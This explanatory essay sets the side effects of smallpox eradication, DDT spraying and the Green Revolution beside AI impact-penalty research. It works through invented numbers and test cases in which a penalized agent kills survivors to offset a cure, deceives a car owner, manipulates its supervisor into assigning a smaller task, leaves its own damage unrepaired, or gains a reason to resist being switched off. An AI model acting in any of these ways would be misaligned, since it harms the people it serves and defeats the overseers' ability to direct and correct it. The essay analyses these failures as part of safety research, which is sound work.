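# Side effects of successful large-scale interventions as evidence about ambitious AI tasks

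## What the comparison is and the terms it needs

A side effect is a change that an action causes besides the intended one. Doctors, economists and sociologists have long studied side effects. More recently, so have researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the field that tries to keep AI from doing harm. They focus on AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking many actions in a row. One idea for making an agent safe is to give it an impact measure, a rule that scores how much the agent changes the world and penalizes it for changes beyond its task. This seems sensible for a small job like painting a car pink, where the agent should leave the rest of the street alone.

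An agent that avoids large changes cannot end a disease, because ending a disease is a large change. *Low impact*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI safety, gives the example of a machine that must cure cancer with as little impact as possible. If it succeeds, fewer people die each year, hospitals earn less and the world's population rises above the level it would otherwise have reached. Nobody who asked for the cure would want the machine to prevent any of this. Yet a simple impact score counts these changes like any others, and a machine that minimises the score might kill enough people to bring the death rate back to its old level. Exempting everything that follows from the cure does not help, because a cure that copied itself until it had consumed the biosphere would then be exempt too. So somebody has to work out, at least roughly, what else happens when a disease ends.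 People have ended diseases and left records, though no machine has ended one so far.

### Who proposes such goals for AI

People who build AI systems propose goals of this size. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, sketched what might happen if everything went right. He guessed that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and that in that time medicine might learn to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, reduce cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan. He also imagined an "AI-driven second Green Revolution" in farming and, in what he called a dream scenario, economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world. He described all of it as guesswork.

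Executives still make the promise two years after the essay. *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026), a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, opens by observing that company executives very commonly defend the race towards superintelligent AI by saying that it will cure cancer. The guest, the physician Emilia Javorsky, thinks the promise is false. According to the magazine The Argument, Amodei's version depends on a model that trains a better model, and so on, until one is capable enough to solve everything. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, has told a smaller story, about a man who treated his dog's cancer with a personalised vaccine. ChatGPT helped him find the right people, machines and techniques, but it did not make the drug. These are outsiders' accounts, and the Center is arguing against the companies, so they are better evidence that executives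 make the claim than of exactly what they claim. Amodei has since published a second long essay, about the dangers of AI. In a commentary, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi found it entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before.

The comparison with past interventions starts from the assumption that AI can do these things and that the agent does what its operators asked. Whether AI can do any of them is a separate dispute.

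### Past successes as a reference class

Amodei points out that top-down campaigns have eradicated diseases, giving smallpox as a completed case, and that many countries have gone from poor to rich. He argues that greater intelligence leads to better decisions of the kind behind these successes, so AI could probably improve them. He is using the successes as a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to inform a forecast about it. An insurer uses a reference class when it sets a new driver's premium from the claims of other drivers of that age.

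Amodei's forecast is about whether the goal is achievable, and he mostly uses past successes to argue that it is. But if the end of smallpox is evidence that people or machines can end other diseases, it should presumably also be evidence about the side effects of ending them. Amodei does predict some side effects. He expects, for example, that much healthier old people would improve the finances of the American pension and health programmes, and that new problems would replace the old ones. But he mostly leaves open what else the past successes did.

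Three conditions decide which interventions belong in the class.

- The intervention was deliberate: somebody chose an aim and said what it was. Without a stated aim there is no way to tell an intended effect from a side effect.
- It was large, meaning that it changed the lives of people across whole countries or continents.
- It succeeded in its stated aim or at least in its immediate one. A failed campaign may do plenty of harm, but it says little about the situation that makes the cancer example difficult, in which the agent does exactly what people wanted.

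Most of the evidence comes from three interventions, the first of which is the eradication of smallpox. In 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign in which health workers vaccinated whole populations, then traced each remaining outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and in 1980 the WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated.

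The second is the use of DDT against malaria. DDT is an insecticide that keeps killing mosquitoes for months after workers spray it on a house's inside walls. Governments used it on a large scale from the mid-1940s, many of them after 1955 as part of a WHO programme to eradicate malaria. The programme did not eradicate the disease worldwide, but spraying greatly reduced it in many countries and helped to end it in some, so the campaigns count as successful in their immediate aim.

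The third is the Green Revolution. Plant breeders in Mexico, and later also in the Philippines, developed short, high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice. Farmers in Asia and Latin America grew them from the 1960s with fertiliser and irrigation. Harvests rose steeply, and India roughly doubled its wheat crop within a few years.

Other people would pick other cases, and the choice matters. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute calls AI a "normal" technology and compares it with electricity and the internet. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work before they gained much. If AI follows that pattern, its effects will arrive over decades. This comparison and the one with large-scale interventions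 can both be right, because they address different things. Electrification seems a reasonable comparison for the spread of AI through an economy, but it is less useful for a single task with a stated goal, since nobody launched it as one campaign whose success could be checked.

### What people intend and what they foresee

The American sociologist Robert Merton wrote the classic paper on side effects, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", in 1936. "Purposive" restricts the subject to people who act with an aim. Merton thought organised action was the better kind to study because organisations usually put their aims in writing. "Unanticipated" means that the people who acted did not foresee the consequence, which is different from not wanting it.

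Merton gave five reasons why people fail to foresee consequences. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists complexity separately, but in Merton's paper it falls under ignorance.

1. Ignorance. A gardener plants a foreign shrub and does not know that it will seed itself across the valley. Sometimes study would have supplied the missing knowledge, and sometimes the situation is too complex for any amount of study.
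2. Error. A doctor gives a patient the drug that cured the previous one and overlooks that the illness is different. Merton was thinking especially of habit, the assumption that what worked before will work again.
3. The "imperious immediacy of interest". A town council wants the jobs from a new factory so badly that it never asks where the waste water will go.
4. Basic values. People may act because duty requires it, whatever the results. Merton took his example from the sociologist Max Weber: Protestants who worked hard and spent little for religious reasons grew rich, and wealth then wore down the austerity that had produced it.
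5. Predictions that people make in public. Karl Marx predicted that workers would grow ever more miserable; the prediction helped to persuade workers to organise, and their unions slowed the process he had described.

A sufficiently intelligent agent would probably know more and make fewer errors, but its actions could still have unintended side effects. Complexity would still limit what it could predict. Amodei himself expects that even very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only marginally further ahead than people and computers can today. Intelligence also doesn't help when the cause is an immediate interest. An agent rewarded only for completing the task has the same reason as the council not to ask about the waste water, however well it could answer the question.

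Later writers, including Merton himself in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, blurred his distinction by using "unintended" and "unanticipated" as if they meant the same. Econlib's encyclopedia entry on the subject still does this when it defines the "law of unintended consequences", according to which people's actions always have effects that are "unanticipated or unintended". The political scientist Frank de Zwart objected to this in 2015. He argued that people anticipate whatever they intend, so unanticipated consequences are always unintended. But people also foresee and accept many consequences they do not want. The side effects of medicines are the plainest case. A doctor who prescribes a drug that causes nausea expects the nausea but does not want it.

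De Zwart's political example is China's one-child policy. By 2010 Chinese parents were having 118 boys for every 100 girls. The shortage of girls was an unintended consequence of the policy, as scholars often say, but there is evidence that officials had foreseen it, went ahead and forbade scholars to study it. When planners foresee a side effect, we should ask why they thought the policy was worth it anyway, or whether they cared about the side effect at all, rather than why they were ignorant of it.

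*Differentiating Unintended Consequences from Unanticipated Ones* (Singh and Kotasthane, 2017) turns de Zwart's argument into a modified framework for policy analysis. Confusing "unintended" with "unanticipated" may also be convenient in technology design, where *Unintended by Design* argues that talk of "unintended consequences" serves to dismiss ethical and political concerns. That suspicion seems fair whenever a company could have known about a harm and calls it unintended, since the word describes the company's motive and the complaint is about its foresight.

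The intended effect of an intervention is the change that people undertook it to produce. A side effect is any other change it causes, good or bad. Good side effects count because an agent that suppressed every side effect would suppress them too. Econlib's first example, Adam Smith's "invisible hand", is a benefit to the public from people who seek only their own gain. A side effect is foreseen if a document dated before it occurred shows that someone involved, or a critic in print, predicted it, and unforeseen otherwise.

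The requirement for a dated document is deliberately strict because after the event many people remember having known. But it misses predictions that nobody wrote down or that officials suppressed, as the Chinese case suggests, so it will make planners look more ignorant than they were. It also counts a prediction by a lone critic whom nobody believed. A foreseen side effect is therefore one that somebody could have warned about, even if the people in charge didn't expect it.

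### Means, success and response

Side effects can be sorted by whether anyone foresaw them or by what causes them. This report uses three rough categories to sort them by cause. The categories were made for these cases and are not established in the literature. A house with mice can illustrate them.

If the owner puts down poison and the neighbour's dog eats some, the dog's poisoning is an effect of the means, because it comes from the way the owner pursued the aim and traps would have avoided it. If the owl in the garden has less to eat once the mice are gone, that is an effect of success, because it would happen whether the owner used poison, traps or a cat. A response effect is a side effect that arises because organisms, people or institutions adapt to what has happened. For example, the landlord might cancel the yearly pest inspection after hearing that the mice are gone, or mice might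 learn to avoid the bait.

These kinds of side effect call for different precautions. An effect of the means may be avoidable with a better method. With an effect of success, the only options are to accept it, treat it separately or give up the aim. A response effect depends on what others do later, so a plan that looks harmless at the start may still go wrong, and someone has to keep monitoring its effects.

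Whether a side effect counts as an effect of the means or of success depends on how the aim is worded. Amodei mentions two ways to end malaria: a vaccine that people need only once, and a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population and could wipe out the mosquitoes. If the aim is to end malaria, whatever happens to the animals that eat mosquitoes is an effect of the means, because the vaccine would have left the mosquitoes alone. More children would survive either way, so the resulting larger population is an effect of success. If the aim were to get rid of mosquitoes, the hunger of the animals that eat them would also be an effect of success. The aim has to be the one that the people who launched the campaign wrote down, so that nobody can change the classification to suit an argument. The WHO's written aim for its DDT programme was to end malaria, so the insecticide's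 harm to other animals counts as an effect of the means.

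## Formal theory of AI agents whose task is itself a large change

Researchers have proposed many impact measures, and most of them fit one formula. The agent gives each plan it considers a score and carries out the plan that scores highest:

score = task value − λ × distance from the baseline

The task value is whatever the designers reward, such as a fall in infections. The baseline is the world with which the agent compares the results of its plan, often the world in which it does nothing. The distance measures how much the two worlds differ. The designers also choose a number λ (lambda), zero or higher, that sets how much task value the agent will give up to avoid one unit of change. The agent ignores its side effects if λ is zero and does nothing if λ is very high.

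*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains why designers might penalize an agent for all change. It is fairly easy to state a task, but nearly impossible to list everything the agent should leave alone. Someone who wants a robot to fetch coffee won't think to tell it to avoid the cat. The penalty replaces the list. It rests on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change that nobody asked for is probably for the worse. That assumption is plausible for a living room, but when people set out to end a disease, it fails for the part of the world they want to change, because that part suits them very badly. This is true even if the assumption holds for everything around it.

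### Choosing a baseline and a distance

Naiff and Goel (2023), reviewing the field in *Low-impact agency*, reject the world's state when the agent started as a baseline for measuring its impact. The world changes without the agent too, and an agent penalized for every difference from the starting state would try to stop other people from changing anything. Most proposals therefore use inaction as the baseline, meaning the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. For a campaign against a disease, that is a world in which the disease goes on killing people.

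Some researchers reset the baseline at every step, so that the agent compares each action only with doing nothing from then on. Whatever it has already changed becomes part of this "stepwise" baseline. One problem is that the baseline can itself be a disaster. If the agent is driving a car into a bend, doing nothing from then on means a crash.

The distance is just as hard to choose. Suppose the agent measures change by how much matter it moves, and finds that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that the planets' orbits will shift over a billion years. By that measure, killing every human being would be a trivial change in comparison. The designers therefore have to tell the agent which features of the world matter. Lindner and colleagues give the more everyday example of an agent that runs a chemical plant and loses points for every kilogram of waste. The agent picks the reaction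 that produces the least waste, even if most of that waste is poisonous and another reaction would produce a larger amount of harmless oxygen.

Other measures are based on what the agent could still achieve rather than on physical matter. Relative reachability penalises the agent for losing the ability to reach states of the world that it could have reached from the baseline. Attainable utility preservation penalises any change, including an improvement, in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a reason for such measures. It proves that if an agent will learn its true goal only later, its best policy until then is to balance pursuing its best guess at that goal against keeping its ability to pursue the goals it might turn out to have. Such an agent avoids breaking a vase because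 somebody may want the vase later. It is less clear how the agent would treat ending a disease. Healthy people can help with almost any project, so a successful campaign might make most of the agent's other goals easier, and attainable utility preservation would count that as impact.

Chaotic systems cause a further problem, because almost any act changes the weather some months later, and with it who meets whom and which children they have. If every plan has the maximum impact, the penalty is the same for all of them and no longer affects the agent's choice. An agent that will disturb the atmosphere whatever it does would then receive no extra penalty for steering a hurricane to serve its goal. Lindner and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which the penalty stops the agent from doing anything until the designers lower the penalty weight λ so far that the agent can also do real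 damage.

One remedy is to compare probabilities and broad totals instead of exact states. The agent can then ignore which particular people exist in fifty years, since it could not have predicted that. But it can predict that more people will exist if it ends a major disease. A coarser measure therefore leaves out unpredictable changes, such as those in the weather, but still registers the larger population that is the main result of success.

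### A worked example

Suppose an agent can end a disease by vaccinating people, and doing so has a task value of 100. (The numbers are invented.) The resulting world is at a distance of 40 from the one in which the agent does nothing. Of this distance, 35 comes from the people who survive and everything they go on to do, and 5 comes from the campaign itself, including used needles, cost and occasional bad reactions to the vaccine.

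Like the machine in the cancer example, the agent could also vaccinate everybody and then push the death rate back up. Pushing the death rate back up is an offsetting action, one whose only purpose is to cancel a consequence of the task and so lower the measured impact. Suppose it removes 30 of the 40 units of distance and leaves no traces of its own.

| Plan | Task value | Distance from the world with the disease | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
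|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vaccinate | 100 | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Vaccinate and offset | 100 | 10 | 90 | 70 |

At λ = 1 the agent vaccinates people and then offsets the effect by killing. Changing λ does not help, because both plans have the same task value and the offset always shortens the distance. The plan with the offset therefore scores 30λ higher than plain vaccination at every λ above zero. Above λ = 2.5 plain vaccination scores less than doing nothing, while vaccination with the offset still beats doing nothing until λ reaches 10. A designer who raised λ to 3 as a precaution would rule out the intended plan, and the agent would still vaccinate and kill.

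*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts while the agent runs, and gives formal guarantees about how often the agent breaks its limits. This may well be an improvement for ordinary tasks, but it would not by itself remove the offset, which comes from how distance is defined.

Banning offsetting altogether would be a mistake. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), an agent opens the front door to go shopping and should close it again, or the wind will knock over a vase. Closing the door offsets an earlier action, as does collecting used needles after a vaccination drive. According to the paper, whether an agent should offset an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task's objective. The paper suggests including effects that are part of the objective in the reward, so that the agent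 loses task value if it undoes them.

In the vaccination example, the designers could assign 70 of the 100 points to the survivors being alive. The agent would then lose 60 points by cancelling 30 of the 35 units of survival. At λ = 1, vaccination with the offset would score 40 − 10 = 30, and plain vaccination would win with 60. But for any λ between 2 and 4, the offset would again be the best plan. The designers have to assign enough points to the survivors' lives, and they are then relying on their own values rather than the penalty to prevent the offset. Lindner and colleagues add that a large reward for the finished state could make the agent ignore harm that comes with that state, and could give the agent a reason to resist being switched off while the reward is still coming in.

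### Changing the baseline

The designers could instead measure distance from a world without the disease. Plain vaccination is then 5 units away, because of the campaign itself, and scores 95 at λ = 1. The offset adds another 30 units, so that plan scores 65. Even doing nothing loses 35 points, because people who are alive in the baseline die. The extra survivors are now an allowed consequence, a large change that follows from completing the task and that the agent should not prevent.

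But somebody has to describe the world without the disease. If the designers define it as the world that follows once the agent's vaccine has worked, they exempt everything the vaccine does, and the problem of the self-copying cancer cure returns. Suppose the agent can release a vaccine that spreads by itself. Releasing it takes only 1 unit of effort, but the vaccine also infects livestock and wild animals, a change of 200. Measured from the world with the disease, this plan has a distance of 236 and a score of −136. If all the results of success are exempt, the plan scores 99 and beats the ordinary campaign.

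Alternatively, the baseline could be a world in which the disease vanished on its own. The runaway vaccine would then lose its advantage, because the baseline would contain no vaccine. The penalty would cover effects of the means but excuse all effects of success, including the bad ones. If the larger population ran short of water, the shortage would be part of the baseline, and an agent that dug wells would be penalized for departing from it.

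Lindner and colleagues suggest a more careful version of this idea using a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events it causes. The agent may offset anything except what the goal itself causes, directly or indirectly. This rule handles the door and the survivors correctly, but it requires a complete graph and a task with a definite end. It also doesn't distinguish good consequences of the goal from bad ones, so the agent may not offset the water shortage, which the goal also causes.

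Perhaps one could separate the effects of success from other side effects without referring to values. The agent might allow only those consequences that nearly every way of completing the task would have, since these would roughly be the effects of success. For example, most ways of curing cancer lead people to notice that they are well, and very few destroy the biosphere. But this rule is not enough, because if most ways of shutting down a nuclear power station released some radioactivity, we would still want the agent to prevent the release rather than produce the typical amount.

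### Large effects from low-impact agents

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) propose the objective U = u − μR for an agent powerful enough to take over the world, where u is the task value, R is the penalty and μ weights the penalty, as λ does. They cap u at a level the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty, so that it can't accept an enormous penalty in return for an enormous gain. Their baseline is the world in which the AI was never successfully turned on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine the starting signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

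"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" defines an agent as low impact if the future looks much the same whether or not the agent is turned on, and it offers several ways to measure this. In one, the designers describe the world with millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The agent estimates how probable each combination of values is with the AI on and with the AI off, and the measure of impact, R, is the largest difference between the two probabilities. The hope is that nobody can seize power without changing some of these values. In another, the impact is low if an ideal observer, looking at the evidence perhaps 50 years later, would struggle to tell whether the AI had ever run. Eradicating smallpox would fail a test like this about as badly as anything people have ever done.

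Armstrong and Levinstein recognize that nobody wants an AI with no effect. The simplest remedy is to start with a huge μ, the weight on the impact penalty, and lower it until the agent does something useful. They don't consider this especially safe, because the agent might do nothing through a million reductions and then something catastrophic at the next one. There may be no safe setting, since the fact that an AI has acted could become news and change economic policy or the future of AI. They prefer to exempt the desired effect from the penalty, because we usually know what good effect we want much better than we know which bad ones to fear.

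The paper's most useful exception here is a comparison that assumes success. In its example, an AI gives stock market advice, and its owners will announce after a year that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold. The AI has to keep the world similar to one in which it was off and the owners made the same announcement because they had been lucky. The owners are rich in that world too, so the AI has no reason to lose their money again. For a disease, the announcement would be that the last case has occurred, and the AI would compare the results of its work with worlds in which people ended the disease without it.

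This method only works if people had a reasonable chance of succeeding alone. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the AI as a "probability pump", which makes more likely something that could have happened anyway. Eradicating smallpox would probably have qualified in 1967. Doubling the human lifespan might not, because the worlds in which people achieve it unaided may be so strange that being similar to them is not reassuring. When the method does work, the AI's success has the same side effects as human success would have had. If people would have ended malaria with DDT, an AI that sprayed DDT would be close to its baseline. The safety rule would then depend partly on what people had done in the past, whether or not anyone had checked that this was acceptable.

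Armstrong and Levinstein also describe two AIs that aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each supplies one coordinate and considers only the case in which the other is off. The laser would miss in that case, so each AI can give the right answer and still count as having a low impact, though together they deflect the asteroid. The method fails if the AIs can look around and notice each other, which makes it a poor fit for a campaign that lasts for years and has to respond to what it finds. Armstrong and Levinstein also mention the same effect as a danger, since many AIs that each have a low impact could have a large impact together.

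### Four test cases

Researchers also test impact measures on small imagined situations in which it seems clear what the agent should do. Four of these situations are relevant to ambitious tasks.

Suppose an agent's task is to bake white bread. It has to grind wheat into flour, which can't be undone, and it should do so. All the well-known methods allow this if λ, the weight on the side-effect penalty, is low enough. But an agent that refused every irreversible act couldn't do the task, nor could it eradicate a disease, since eradication is meant to be irreversible.

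Suppose an agent paints a car pink. The owner will be astonished and tell everyone online, which changes the contents of many minds and computers in ways that are hard to reverse. The agent should let this happen, but if its baseline is a world in which it never acted, it has a reason to trick the owner into not seeing the new colour. This trick would be a harmless version of the killing in the vaccination example.

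The case closest to a long campaign is an agent that has built most of a nuclear power plant but not the safety features. If it stops now, the plant will start up and leak radiation. The agent should obviously finish the job, but a stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing from now on, so preventing the leak counts as a new impact. The stepwise baseline therefore removes the agent's incentive to repair its own damage along with its incentive to kill survivors. An agent that discovered halfway through a spraying programme that the insecticide was killing birds would have the same reason not to clean up.

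In the last case, an agent gets one task a day from its supervisor. One evening it predicts that tomorrow's task will probably be something that changes the whole world, such as creating a new ice age. It could greatly reduce its total impact by manipulating the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch instead. The researcher who compiled these cases thought that every method published by then, in its standard form, failed this one, although he was unsure about the stepwise baselines. Some people argue that the agent should manipulate an untrustworthy supervisor. But if a legitimate government were about to ask for the end of malaria, an agent that talked it out of the idea would be disobedient and harmful, even though it had followed its penalty correctly.

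### Objectives that leave things out

The case for some penalty is still strong, because an agent without one may do worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The designers give a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps improving the world, as measured by that objective, for as long as it can.

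A health ministry that tells a robot only to reduce infections shows what goes wrong. As long as a single nurse works on a maternity ward, the robot can move her to the infection campaign and do slightly better. If the process settles down anywhere, it does so with every unmentioned attribute at its lowest possible level. That may still be tolerable if the lowest level is not too bad. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't:

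- For any level of overall welfare, the possible worlds that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to ensure this.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, people's welfare eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the designers specified and however the robot carries out its task. Welfare may rise at first. In the paper's example of a content recommendation system, it rises, levels off and then falls.

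These assumptions only partly fit a public-health campaign. The stated aim omits things that people value, and nurses and money are limited. But once a disease has no cases left, moving another nurse to the campaign achieves nothing, whereas in the model there is always more to gain. The theorem becomes relevant again if the agent's goal includes being certain that the disease is gone. The agent could then keep searching villages forever to raise its confidence, say from 99.9% to 99.99%, and take nurses from maternity wards to do it.

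The robot in the model also keeps its original objective throughout. Governments can cut a campaign's budget or change its instructions, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such corrections help. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, people can keep updating the objective and gain at each step, until the attributes matter about equally at the margin. An AI that fits a century of medical progress into a decade might change the world too quickly for this to work.

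The theorem is also limited to one kind of side effect, in which the agent takes resources from something people value. Many side effects of how an agent carries out its task are of this kind. But population growth after a disease ends does not come from taking resources away from anything. People also disagree about whether that growth is good, which is hard to express in a model where more of everything is always better.

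Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is a robot that holds all the unmentioned attributes constant, so any gain on the stated objective is a real gain. This is what one wants for a modest task. But if the task is to end a disease and nobody has mentioned population, the robot can hold population constant only by offsetting the change that ending the disease would cause, or by leaving the disease alone.

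*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises its designers' stated objective will cause a catastrophe unless they can supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want. A less capable agent can improve on the present state of affairs. This is a problem for ambitious tasks, because those are the tasks people want very capable agents for.

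These results use the word "baseline" differently from the penalty formula. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, research on side effects uses the baseline to measure how much an agent has changed, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use it to judge how well things are going. Ending smallpox was a very large change from the first kind of baseline, and most people would say it left the world far above the second. An impact penalty uses change as a stand-in for harm, which is least accurate for a successful campaign because the large change makes people better off.

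### What penalties can and cannot do

Alexander Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation with colleagues, accepts with some qualifications that low-impact agents can't do really ambitious things, at least for now. He does not think this undermines his main reasons for the research. He thinks the research explains what it means for one agent to affect another, and lets researchers define power mathematically and prove when agents with very different goals will all tend to seek it. He also saw smaller practical uses, such as a warehouse robot whose mistakes stay minor, or a system that only answers technical questions and helps people design better AI. He was not optimistic about using impact penalties for AI that transforms the world, and he expected that even with a perfect measure of impact, somebody would eventually allow too much of it.

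Sceptics argue that any definition of "impact" must either depend on human values, fail to prevent some catastrophe, or stop the agent from doing anything useful. Defenders reply that nobody has yet described a terrible outcome that is low in impact by an objective standard. That seems a reasonable defence of impact penalties as a safeguard against catastrophe, but it does not help with outcomes that are excellent and high in impact.

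For the interventions in the historical record, the theory predicts fairly definitely that penalties should reduce effects of the means. Suppose that in the vaccination example a cleaner campaign would cause 2 units of change instead of 5. At λ = 1, the cleaner campaign scores 63 and the original 60 if the baseline is the world with the disease, or 98 and 95 if it is the world without it. The agent prefers the cleaner campaign under either baseline, provided that the measure captures the kind of side effect involved.

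For the effects of success, however, the choice of baseline reverses what the agent should do. If the baseline is the world with the disease, the agent should undo the increase in survivors, but if it is the world without the disease, the agent should protect them. The formula does not determine which baseline is right. Naiff and Goel argue that people agree more readily about what is impactful than about what is good; Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a large change. If so, a penalty could identify the large consequences of ending a disease, but people would still have to decide which of them to allow.

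## The documentary record of smallpox eradication

The people who ended smallpox wrote down what they expected to happen afterwards, so we can compare dated predictions with outcomes, which is unusual for an intervention. A Global Commission of scientists and health officials certified that the disease was gone, and on 8 May 1980 WHO's member states accepted its findings and 19 recommendations for the following years. *Post-Eradication Operations*, a chapter of WHO's official history of the campaign, reprints the recommendations and records what officials did about them up to 1986. Later studies cover the next forty years.

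### What the campaign achieved

When the intensified campaign began in 1967, smallpox was infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year and killing about 2 million. Governments reported only about 130,000 of that year's cases. The last outbreak, in 1978, came from a laboratory, and nobody is known to have caught the disease since.

WHO first planned to vaccinate so many people that the virus would run out of hosts. In 1962 it defined eradication as three years without a case after a satisfactory vaccination programme. By 1967 its experts were asking instead whether the virus had stopped passing from person to person, and the campaign came to rely on tracing outbreaks. Health workers could end a chain of infection by isolating each patient and concentrating vaccination on the people likely to be infected next. *The Certification of Eradication*, another chapter of the official history,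 explains why smallpox was a suitable target. No animal carried the virus, infections without symptoms were rare and did not spread it, and it never lay dormant in people who had recovered.

Officials then had to show that the disease was absent. WHO required at least two years of active searching after the last known case. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, searchers found outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after transmission had supposedly stopped, well within the two years. The Commission expected reports of suspected smallpox to continue for several years, and WHO received 131 between 1980 and 1986. All were false alarms, mostly chickenpox, measles or mistakes by journalists. The Commission's central prediction, that smallpox would not return as an endemic disease, has also held.

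Governments could therefore stop vaccinating. At the end of 1980, 52 countries still ran routine programmes, and by the end of 1983 only two did. Stopping saved money and spared people a vaccine that occasionally kills, but it also removed the protection that the vaccine had incidentally given against mpox.

### The prediction about monkeypox

Monkeypox, which WHO renamed mpox in 2022, is caused by a relative of the smallpox virus that lives in African forest animals, probably squirrels and other rodents. Scientists discovered the virus in 1958 in captive monkeys in Copenhagen. The first recognised human patient was a nine-month-old boy in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in 1970. The rash looks so much like that of smallpox that doctors could hardly have noticed the disease until smallpox had left the area.

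The smallpox vaccine protects against monkeypox as well. The Commission wrote that human monkeypox might be expected "perhaps to show some increase" as vaccination stopped and immunity waned, but it thought the virus had little ability to spread between people. It recommended ending vaccination everywhere, including in countries where monkeypox occurred, and asked WHO to monitor the disease until 1985 and then reassess.

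WHO and the Zairian government set up surveillance for human monkeypox at 154 hospitals, dispensaries and other health units, in areas with about 5 million inhabitants. Anyone who reported a case could earn a reward of about $90. Recorded cases in Zaire rose from 7 in 1981 to 86 in 1984, largely because more people were looking. *Human Monkeypox and Other Poxvirus Infections of Man*, also from the official history, nevertheless describes what appears to be a real increase in 1983 and 1984, and suggests the growing number of unvaccinated children as one possible cause. But the chapter later finds no reason to believe that the disease was becoming more common. The predicted effect may already have been visible, but the people who found it gave it little weight.

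The greater concern was whether monkeypox could sustain itself in people. That depends on R, the number of people the average patient infects. An epidemic can grow if R is above 1, but every chain of infection eventually dies out if R is below 1. Evidence from households was reassuring, since about 16% of unvaccinated people who lived with a monkeypox patient caught the disease, compared with 58% for smallpox.

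Zdenek Jezek and colleagues used these data in a stochastic model, in which chance determines whom each patient infects. About 70% of the population in the data had been vaccinated, and the team ran the model for vaccination rates of 50%, 25% and zero. Chains of infection grew longer as the rate fell, but all died out after at most 11 rounds. In *The transmission potential of monkeypox virus in human populations* (1988), Paul Fine and colleagues likewise predicted larger and longer outbreaks, but concluded that the virus would not persist in people even if nobody was vaccinated.

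The official history also argues that monkeypox had presumably lived in these forests for centuries, close to people who were almost all unvaccinated until about 1967, without ever establishing itself among them. But smallpox was still circulating before 1967, and its survivors were presumably immune to monkeypox as well. The argument therefore doesn't cover a population with neither smallpox nor the vaccine, which had not existed there before.

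In March 1986 WHO's Committee on Orthopoxvirus Infections concluded that monkeypox was not a serious public health problem and recommended that WHO phase out its work on the disease. The committee drew its members from the Commission and had the same chairman, so largely the same people made the prediction and assessed it. *Human poxvirus infection after the eradication of smallpox* records that the WHO unit responsible closed on 31 December 1987. The decision was defensible, since doctors had found only 331 cases among about 5 million people in five years. But the reassuring forecast was about an unvaccinated population, and WHO stopped looking for cases while that population was still growing up.

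### What a second count found

Reporting was patchy for most of the next twenty years. *Monkeypox* (1997), a clinical commentary, raised concern about how often the disease spread between people during an outbreak in Zaire in 1996 and 1997. Even so, nobody repeated the careful counting of the 1980s until late 2005.

Rimoin, Mulembakani and colleagues describe that new count in *Major increase in human monkeypox incidence 30 years after smallpox vaccination campaigns* (2010). They placed a trained surveillance officer with a motorcycle in each of nine neighbouring health zones in central Congo. From November 2005 to November 2007, local health workers notified the officers of anyone with a fever and a blistering rash, and laboratories tested scabs and blister fluid for monkeypox DNA. They confirmed 760 cases, or 5.5 per 10,000 people a year. WHO had also monitored one of the zones, Kole, in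 the 1980s. The rate there had since risen twentyfold, from 0.72 to 14.42 per 10,000.

| Age in years | Yearly cases per 10,000 in Kole, 1981–86 | Yearly cases per 10,000 in Kole, 2006–07 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 1.48 | 21.12 |
| 5–9 | 2.34 | 20.96 |
| 10–14 | 0.47 | 22.28 |
| 15–19 | 0 | 16.12 |
| 20–24 | 0 | 16.32 |
| 25–29 | 0.31 | 11.77 |
| 30 and over | 0 | 2.01 |
| All ages | 0.72 | 14.42 |

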